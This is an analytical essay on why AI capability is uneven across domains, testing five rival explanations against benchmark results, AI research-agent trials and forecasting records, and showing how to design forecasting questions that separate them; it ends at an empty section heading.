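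Outcomes this rare are also a weak signal for training. The trial's central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, the tool did not change the outcome for roughly 995 of every 1,000 patients, and a model could learn nothing about its advice from their results. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital stays and deaths. Their trial was published about a year after enrollment ended, by which time OpenAI had released several newer models.

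### Speed or usable past answers

Having usable past answers seems to matter more than getting new ones quickly. Outcomes in the Penda trial arrived within 14 days, much sooner than the answers to many questions in a four-month Metaculus Cup, but AI has succeeded much more clearly in forecasting. The comparison is imperfect because the trial tested people using a general model not trained on the clinics' outcomes.

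Speed still matters because researchers can't run a leak-proof test until new answers arrive, and a slow trial may evaluate a model that is already out of date. When the answer isn't in the archive, as with the benefit of a new treatment, researchers have to wait for it.

Two medical tasks would separate the effect of fast outcomes from that of usable records better than forecasting and treatment do. One is predicting from a ten-year-old scan whether the patient later developed cancer. The answer took years to arrive, but it is already in the records and can be used to score any prediction. The other is choosing between two antibiotics for an infection that clears up within a week. The outcome comes quickly, but each record shows only the result of the drug the patient took. If speed matters more, models should become reliable at choosing the antibiotic before predicting cancer from the scans.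 The evidence so far suggests they will do better on the scans, unless hospitals start assigning antibiotics at random and recording the results.

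## Solving set problems and choosing research questions

Scientists can pursue only a few of the questions open to them. The published record shows how those turned out but not what the others would have led to, just as a doctor who chooses between two antibiotics sees only the effect of the one prescribed. Scientists also wait longer than doctors for feedback, since it can take other researchers a decade to discover whether a result is useful.

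Solving a problem that somebody has already posed and choosing which question to work on are different skills. Everyone who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem knew what would count as success, but nobody can check in advance whether a new question deserves five years of work. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it also covers judging how much to trust a result and when to abandon an approach. A student whose supervisor chooses her question therefore still needs some taste.

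### What each explanation forecasts

If verifiability explains uneven capability, the gap between solving set problems and choosing research questions should widen. Developers can train models on problems with checkable answers, but the value of a research question becomes clear too slowly and unreliably to serve as a reward. If task length limits models, the gap should close as they become able to complete longer tasks, because a model that can carry out a six-month project must be able to make the choices the project involves.

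The data-abundance explanation implies that models will learn research taste from past papers, since these have citation counts and some have published reviews. The tacit-knowledge explanation implies that taste will stay with people who learned it by working beside good scientists, much as Polanyi's medical students learned at the bedside. The commercial-effort explanation implies quick gains, because the leading laboratories want to automate research. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

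### Problems that somebody has posed

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test, consists of unpublished problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

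Epoch AI corrected the problem set before Astra's test, so Astra's score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. Access doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The samples are too small for that difference to mean much.

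Epoch AI's other test uses problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom has catalogued problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two, and four other leading models solved none.

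The Lean requirement makes this harder than ordinary mathematics. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the Lean library lacked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

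Models do better on smaller problems. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. The best system, which combined many calls to Astra, solved nine for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36.

People used their own taste to choose the problems in all these tests. Bloom accepted only problems whose solutions a person could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Many other Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to rate the significance of its other open problems, according to *About FrontierMath*. The scores are therefore strong evidence that AI has become better at solving problems, but they provide almost no information about how well it chooses them.

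### Handing over a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a skill between solving set problems and choosing research questions. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power and web access to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

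The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Both graders said their own early ideas had resembled the agents' first hypotheses. This fits the data-abundance explanation, since a model trained on thousands of papers should be able to propose a sensible starting point.

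The agents did badly once those ideas ran into problems. They tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no working method existed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

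The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training models to do research. Because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether these reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected anything. Giving the reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished human-written papers would show which.

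Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Still, a second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same faults. This agent, however, overspent early and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Before the experiment, twelve colleagues gave a median probability of 30% that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

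A defender of the task-horizon explanation could have predicted these failures too, because the original papers had taken months. As the days passed, the agents also forgot instructions such as the page limit, as often happens on long tasks. But lack of time wasn't the main obstacle, and Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same weaknesses.

Agents have done much better at AI research problems with a defined score. Anthropic describes a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which scored methods by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't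 transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

This contrast favors the verifiability explanation. Both cases are AI research, which has plenty of published text and which laboratories are eager to automate, so neither data abundance nor commercial effort readily explains the difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the company itself reported the successful case and the tasks differed in more than whether they had a score.

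### What the laboratories report about themselves

The laboratories' other measures are also self-reported, and outsiders can't check most of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the claim is about tasks that somebody has set.

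OpenAI also reports that its agents work 3.1 days for every day of human work in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text the agents produce, but this is weak evidence that they can't plan. Decisions take far fewer words than the code that carries them out, so planning would be a small share even if agents made every decision.

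Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in records of its researchers' sessions with Claude when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the idea from Mythos Preview in 64% of cases in April 2026.

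Those moments favor the model, because Anthropic selected them for the researcher's poor choices. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure holds for Mythos Preview and that a share w of a researcher's decisions are poor ones. The model would then have the better suggestion this often:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

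This exceeds one half only if w is above about 68%, and few researchers at a leading laboratory can be choosing badly two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that judgment is improving, though it amounts to only about 17 more moments out of 129. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods could give a model the judgment to choose its own problems. But it also suggests that models may eventually acquire this judgment, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

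### Learning taste from the record

Developers could try to teach research taste in the way they train forecasters on past events. They would show a model two papers from the same field and year, ask which one other researchers cited more over the next ten years, and reward the right answer. The citation counts already exist, so checking answers would be quick and easy. If the method worked, it would support the data-abundance explanation, although a defender of the verifiability explanation could also cite it as evidence, because the citation counts make the answers verifiable.

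However, citations are a doubtful measure of a good question. Researchers choose a question before they know the result, whereas the archive contains mostly projects that produced a result. Suppose, for illustration, that a risky question has a 10% chance of producing a paper with 300 citations, and a safe one has an 80% chance of producing a paper with 20.

| | Chance of a paper | Citations if published | Average per attempt |
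|---|---|---|---|
| Risky question | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Safe question | 80% | 20 | 16 |

Counting failures, the risky question is about twice as good a bet as the safer one. A model trained only on published papers would rate it 15 times as good, based on 300 citations against 20. It would learn to recognize success without learning how often people fail. Fashionable topics also get more citations, so a model trained on citations might learn to favor whatever is popular.

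Peer reviews arrive sooner but are very noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of them, so reviewing removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

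Later use is probably a fairer measure than citations, since a researcher can cite a paper out of politeness without relying on its results. Lean could make use easy to count in mathematics, because a formal proof identifies every earlier result it depends on. AI laboratories can measure use more quickly. OpenAI describes much of its research as an effort to get improvements into its core models, and it can see within months whether an idea has been adopted there. The verifiability explanation therefore implies that models will develop taste sooner in AI research than in fields such as ecology, which have no comparable test. Even then, a reward for quick adoption would favor small improvements over ideas that take years to prove useful.

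### Trying everything instead of choosing

Taste matters because people have time to try only a few ideas. A laboratory that can afford to try them all needs less taste, as OpenAI showed with its batch of about 4,000 mathematical problems. At Epoch AI's budget of $300 per problem, attempting all 652 open Erdős problems would cost about $196,000.

Epoch AI's own further attempts show how much of such spending is wasted. It gave Astra larger budgets and repeated tries at the 68 chosen problems, and the model solved five of them at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, but the successful ones together cost less than $6,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed. Someone who could have predicted which five problems Astra would solve would have saved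 about 97% of the money, so being able to judge which problems are ready to be solved is still valuable.

Mass trial also depends on checking attempts quickly. Lean can check thousands of proofs, but Kirgis and colleagues found that an expert needs days to grade a research paper in depth. At two days each, 1,000 AI-written papers would take one person about eight working years. Even in mathematics, checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether the result is worth reading. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in October complained that laboratories had flooded their field with almost impenetrable papers.

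Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much work this leaves to people. A project consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are new enough that the AI can't guess what the person wants. Human effort is:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The other terms are the effort per decision spent checking the work, correcting errors and dividing the project into parts. Even if better AI reduces all three to zero, a person still has to make the new decisions. If ν is 0.1, a person makes 100 new decisions in a project of 1,000 decisions and 200 in a project of 2,000.

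Liang argues that even perfect checking leaves ν unchanged, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell anyone what the right answer is. This claim is too strong for problems like AlphaEvolve's, where the system finds the answer by testing many candidates. Liang's formula for checkable work allows for this by multiplying ν by (1 − αv), where v is how checkable the work is and α is how often the AI corrects its own mistakes. With α at 0.8, perfect checking cuts the 100 human decisions to 20, while work that nobody can check still needs all 100. Liang assumes that the AI learns nothing during a project, and names learning on the job as the most likely way for the model to fail.

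If this is roughly right, trying large numbers of ideas can replace taste only where results can be checked, so it widens the gap that the verifiability explanation forecasts. Anthropic replies that the gap may not slow AI research much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But it also says that its staff, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas than it can pursue. When ideas are plentiful and the computing power to test them is scarce, choosing among them matters more.

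Mass trial could also help models acquire taste by showing how the ideas that researchers would reject turn out, information that the archive lacks. A laboratory could test every idea on a list, including those its researchers would have rejected, and train a model on several thousand such trials. The model and a group of experienced researchers could then each rank 500 new ideas before the laboratory tested them all. If the model's top 50 ideas succeeded as often as the researchers' top 50, the model would have learned from records a skill that, according to the tacit-knowledge explanation, can be learned only through apprenticeship. If the researchers stayed well ahead however many trials the model was trained on, their advantage would probably come from experience that the records leave out.

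## Which explanation makes the most testable near-term predictions

Someone who expects AI to remain bad at choosing research questions should say when and how anyone could prove her wrong. A sharp prediction passes four tests:

- It names a date.
- It gives a number.
- It rules out something that people who hold a rival explanation expect.
- Nobody can rescue it afterwards by redefining its terms.

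Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came close in January 2026. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by December 31 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The forecast has a date and a number, but it fails the third test because supporters of all five explanations expect rapid gains in software. It only partly passes the fourth because METR needed new tasks to measure 24 hours accurately, and Cotra acknowledged that these would change the mix of tasks.

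Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" by early 2027 but defines it loosely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more precise definition before putting the chance at around 6%. Even a precise definition can be impractical to test. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, but no company is likely to try this.

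### Ten domains and five explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. "Fast" means AI catches up with skilled people sooner than in most work, and "slow" means later. "No commitment" means the explanation makes no prediction.

| Domain | Verifiability | Data abundance | Tacit knowledge | Task horizon | Commercial effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Fast | Slow | No commitment | Slow | No commitment |
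| Informal proof | Slow | Fast | No commitment | Fast | No commitment |
| Short fiction | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Legal advice | Slow | Fast | Slow | No commitment | Fast |
| Walking robots | Fast | Slow | Slow | No commitment | Fast |
| Robots handling soft objects | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Troubleshooting at the lab bench | Slow | Fast | Slow | No commitment | No commitment |
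| Forecasting events months ahead | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | No commitment |
| Choosing medical treatments | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | No commitment |
| Choosing research questions | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast |

Verifiability and data abundance make predictions in all ten rows, tacit knowledge in eight, task horizon in seven and commercial effort in five. No other explanation makes the same predictions as verifiability in the two rows on proof, and only data abundance predicts fast progress in troubleshooting. Every prediction made by the other three explanations is shared by at least one rival.

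The verifiability and tacit knowledge explanations make the same forecast in seven of the eight rows where both make one, and differ only on walking robots. Slow progress in law, fiction or medicine would therefore be little evidence for one over the other. Verifiability and data abundance are much easier to tell apart, because their forecasts differ in nine of the ten rows.

Some cells are debatable, and changing one can change the counts. If past events count as a way to check forecasts, verifiability predicts fast progress in forecasting, and tacit knowledge becomes the only explanation that predicts slow progress there. The two rows on proof also cover the same contest from opposite sides, so the two predictions that only verifiability makes should count as one.

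### Dates, numbers and yardsticks

The task-horizon explanation is the only one that regularly produces dated numbers, because METR's trend gives a doubling time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) assumed a doubling every six or seven months and forecast that models would complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. The 2027 date was too late, since *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update put leading models at about a work week, with task length doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

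These dates apply mainly to software. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a date forecast for programming can't be applied to legal advice.

METR's task set is also near the limit of what it can measure. In April, its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

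New tasks can change the trend even if the models stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, and the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models measured on both versions and estimated that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale would then double every 5.8 months on the new one. The sample is small, however, and the data are also consistent with almost no change in the doubling time.

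Such changes affect published dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The reasons for the move included the switch to METR's new version and results from new models.

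For very long tasks, forecasters may also disagree about what "length" means. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra describes a colleague's proposal to count the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would take. If a project would take one programmer 12 months but a large team three months, the two measures differ by a factor of four. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that difference equals eight months of progress. A forecaster has to choose a measure in advance to pass the fourth test.

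The verifiability explanation predicts the order in which AI will master different domains but gives few dates. Apart from one forecast for 2027, Wei offers only "the next few years". The order can still be proved wrong without dates. Under verifiability, the table lists two domains as "fast" and eight as "slow", which makes 16 predictions that AI will master one domain before another. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, which fits the general order.

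The data-abundance explanation could give numerical forecasts with dates if somebody measured the data. For example, if the robotics start-up Generalist kept collecting recordings at the pace it has claimed, its stock would grow about 3.8-fold between April 2026 and the end of 2028. Its robots' failure rate would fall by about three-quarters if returns to data were fast, but by only about a quarter at the slow returns in Farboodi and colleagues' simulations. For a task whose recordings are public, a forecaster could measure both the hours recorded and the rate of return.

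The tacit knowledge explanation mostly leads to predictions about what AI will *not* do, and one clear success can refute such a prediction. But it is hard to get the explanation's defenders to agree beforehand on what would count as success. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* introduces its virology test by noting that science often relies on "hard-to-find tacit knowledge". Once models beat the experts, anyone who had accepted the test as a measure of that knowledge had to give up the strong version of the explanation, but others could dismiss the result.

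People often use commercial effort to explain gains only after they have happened. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) says that if Claude's gains in working independently hold up, they will have come from Anthropic training it on tasks that require this, not from general reasoning. That may be right, but outsiders could not have used this explanation to forecast the gains. Costa found no public estimate even of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models in his sample, including every one released in 2026.

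Investment is hard to predict even when it is public. The annual State of AI Report forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

### Forecasts that have come due

Cotra revised her January forecast within a few weeks, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She then guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

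The revised forecast may prove less accurate than the original. If "about a work week" means 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the revised one is too high by a factor of at least 2.5. But the year isn't over, unreleased models may be better, and Cotra doubted that METR could write tasks long enough to find out.

She also thought that by the end of 2026 AI probably could not write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would accept. She was about 80% sure of each such forecast. OpenAI's October manuscripts have probably proved her wrong, though journals have yet to judge most of them. A defender could argue that the model did not start "from scratch" because it was given the problem, so this forecast doesn't fully pass the fourth test.

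Results overtook expert panels' forecasts even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

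The institute's panel later forecast METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

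The experts' median forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the median forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied a doubling roughly every seven months. But the median expert gave only a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling about every three years after 2026. Few of the experts can have been extrapolating METR's trend.

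Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results with the median forecasts of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI and expected it to advance quickly.

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
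| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

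*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred on most numerical measures in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that these measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by the middle of the year, compared with the 85% the scenario predicted. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of the project's central trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

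That central trajectory put the 80% horizon at about three work weeks by the end of 2026. This looks far too high, because METR's latest figure is about one work week, even though its headline horizon only requires 50% success. Naam finds a larger gap in OpenAI's internal work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

### Wrong explanation or wrong pace?

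If forecasters' only error had been to underestimate the general pace of progress, all their forecasts would have been too low, and many were. In a 2022 tournament scored in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes earlier contests, from 2021 to 2023, in which both groups also underestimated benchmark scores.

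Cotra's January miss is also a matter of pace. Her median implied that the horizon would double about every five months, but it seems to have doubled about every three and a half. She could have gotten it right by assuming a faster rate, without changing her explanation.

The pace of improvement may have changed during 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks.

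But pace can't explain all the misses. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, while the 421 forecasters were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Their written reasons suggest that beliefs about developers misled them on both benchmarks. Some expected fast progress on SWE-bench because laboratories optimize for it, and many expected low reported scores on Cybench because companies wouldn't want to advertise hacking skills. Only a few dozen people gave reasons, and Epoch AI's author thinks the SWE-bench miss could be due to chance.

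The clearest evidence for one of the five explanations comes from two forecasts about biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a similar mix of forecasters about the laboratory trial with beginners. The forecasters expected far more of the AI group to complete the core tasks than the 5.2% who did. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%.

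The forecasters were therefore too pessimistic about written troubleshooting and too optimistic about bench work. The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that contrast, while a general error about the pace of progress would not explain it. But the forecasters were also too optimistic about the group without AI, so part of their error about bench work came from underestimating how hard the tasks were for any beginner.

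After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. These forecasts give specific numbers and years, which the tacit-knowledge explanation usually lacks in this domain. A much higher success rate in a repeat would count against the forecasts.

### Sharp forecasts and true explanations

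A more precise forecast can gain or lose more support from a result, but it is not evidence until the result arrives. Suppose a result could fall into any of ten ranges. One forecaster puts 90% on a single range and divides the rest equally among the other nine, while another puts 10% on each. The likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster if the result falls in her chosen range, and 9 to 1 in favor of the second if it falls anywhere else.

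A correct date may not support the explanation behind it either, because people can predict a trend well without knowing its cause. In the 2022 tournament, neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities. METR's trend could continue because models improve at everything together, even if task length is not what limits them. A software horizon that reaches a month on schedule would therefore confirm the trend without showing what caused it.

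Much of the task-horizon explanation's precision also comes from measurements METR paid for. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of the public record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program. No comparable program measures how many recordings exist of lawyers advising clients, or how long an expert needs to check their advice. The data-abundance and verifiability explanations may look vaguer partly because nobody has paid for such measurements, and either could still be more accurate.

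## Designing forecasting questions for 2026–2028 that tell the explanations apart

A forecasting question can help show why AI capability is uneven, but only if people who hold different explanations expect different answers. Scientists and statisticians have worked out ways to find such questions.

### Experiments that rule something out

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other sciences. He credited their researchers' habit of listing several hypotheses, designing and running an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeating the process with the hypotheses that remained.

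One of his examples is benzene, whose molecule contains a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists once disagreed about whether the bonds in the ring alternate between two kinds or are all the same. Attaching two different groups to the ring should give five distinct compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are all the same. Chemists found three, which settled the matter without precise measurement.

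Platt also tells a story, possibly invented, about a chemistry professor who explained to his class why a bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the table showed it was shorter, the professor explained that just as easily. Someone who says that developers "haven't bothered yet" whenever a model fails can likewise explain any result. Platt recommended asking of any theory, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?"

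AI results rarely exclude an explanation so cleanly, because they are noisy and most explanations can be adjusted slightly to fit them. In 1975 the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov worked out how to choose experiments in that situation. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, credit them with the "T-optimality" criterion. The experimenter adjusts the rival model to fit as well as it can, then takes measurements where even that best version misses by the most. Atkinson explains that, for linear models, this gives the statistical test its greatest power, or chance of detecting a real difference.

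Suppose the true curve is y = x² between −1 and 1, and the rival model is a straight line. An experimenter who measures only at the two ends gets y = 1 at both, and a flat line fits perfectly. The best plan for telling the two apart puts half the measurements in the middle and a quarter at each end. The best-fitting line is then y = 0.5, which misses every measurement by 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier invented example of a system that fails 40% of its tasks. With 10 and then 100 times as many recordings, the tacit-knowledge forecast was a failure rate of 31% and then 30%, while data abundance with slow returns gave 25% and 16%. But a defender of data abundance could choose an even slower rate of improvement that matches the 31%, which would imply 24% with 100 times as many recordings. The gap between the two forecasts at that point would shrink from 14 percentage points to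 6, about the margin of error of a 200-task test. A laboratory would therefore need three amounts of data and perhaps 800 tasks, which would cut the margin to about three points.

### What moves forecasters who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has searched for informative questions about a different dispute, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates of extinction risk.

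Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. That result comes from eight people's quick judgments about remote events. Even the best question, whatever its resolution date, would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only about 6%.

Strong disagreements are hard to resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Both groups learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but the best short-term question they found would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Disputes about uneven capability should be easier to settle, because the rival explanations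 lead to different forecasts for the next two years.

Conditional questions can help tell the explanations apart even though no event will directly show which one is right. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters estimate the chance of one event given the outcome of another. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that AI will match lawyers' advice on settling cases by 2030, first supposing that expert readers prefer AI fiction by the end of 2027 and then supposing that they don't. Someone who thinks data abundance explains uneven capability should give quite different estimates, because both fields have plenty of text. Someone who credits commercial effort should give nearly equal estimates, because success in fiction reveals little about spending on law. Researchers can observe both events, so they can score the forecasts without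 first agreeing on a theory.

### How much a question can teach

Researchers can estimate the value of a question before anyone knows the answer. They need the probability of a yes under each explanation and a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If the explanations are equally likely, then:

expected information gain = H(average probability) − average of H(probability under each explanation)

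The first term is how unsure someone is about the answer without knowing which explanation is right. The second is how unsure they would be, on average, if they knew. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the explanation, which is also how much the answer is expected to reveal about which explanation is right. McCaslin and colleagues also measured their questions by the reduction in entropy.

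The table compares two invented questions under five equally likely explanations.

| | Blunt question | Sharp question |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of yes | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Average entropy | 0.915 | 0.469 |
| Expected information gain | 0.085 bits | 0.51 bits |

The sharp question is six times as informative as the blunt one. A yes to the sharp question would raise the probability of two explanations from 20% to 43% each and lower the other three to about 5% each. A yes to the blunt question would raise the explanation it favors only to 32%.

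Five equally likely explanations amount to 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and the sharp question would be expected to remove about 22% of it. A yes-or-no question can provide at most 1 bit, so identifying one of the five explanations takes at least three questions, even if everyone were certain of their forecasts.

### Rules for writing the questions

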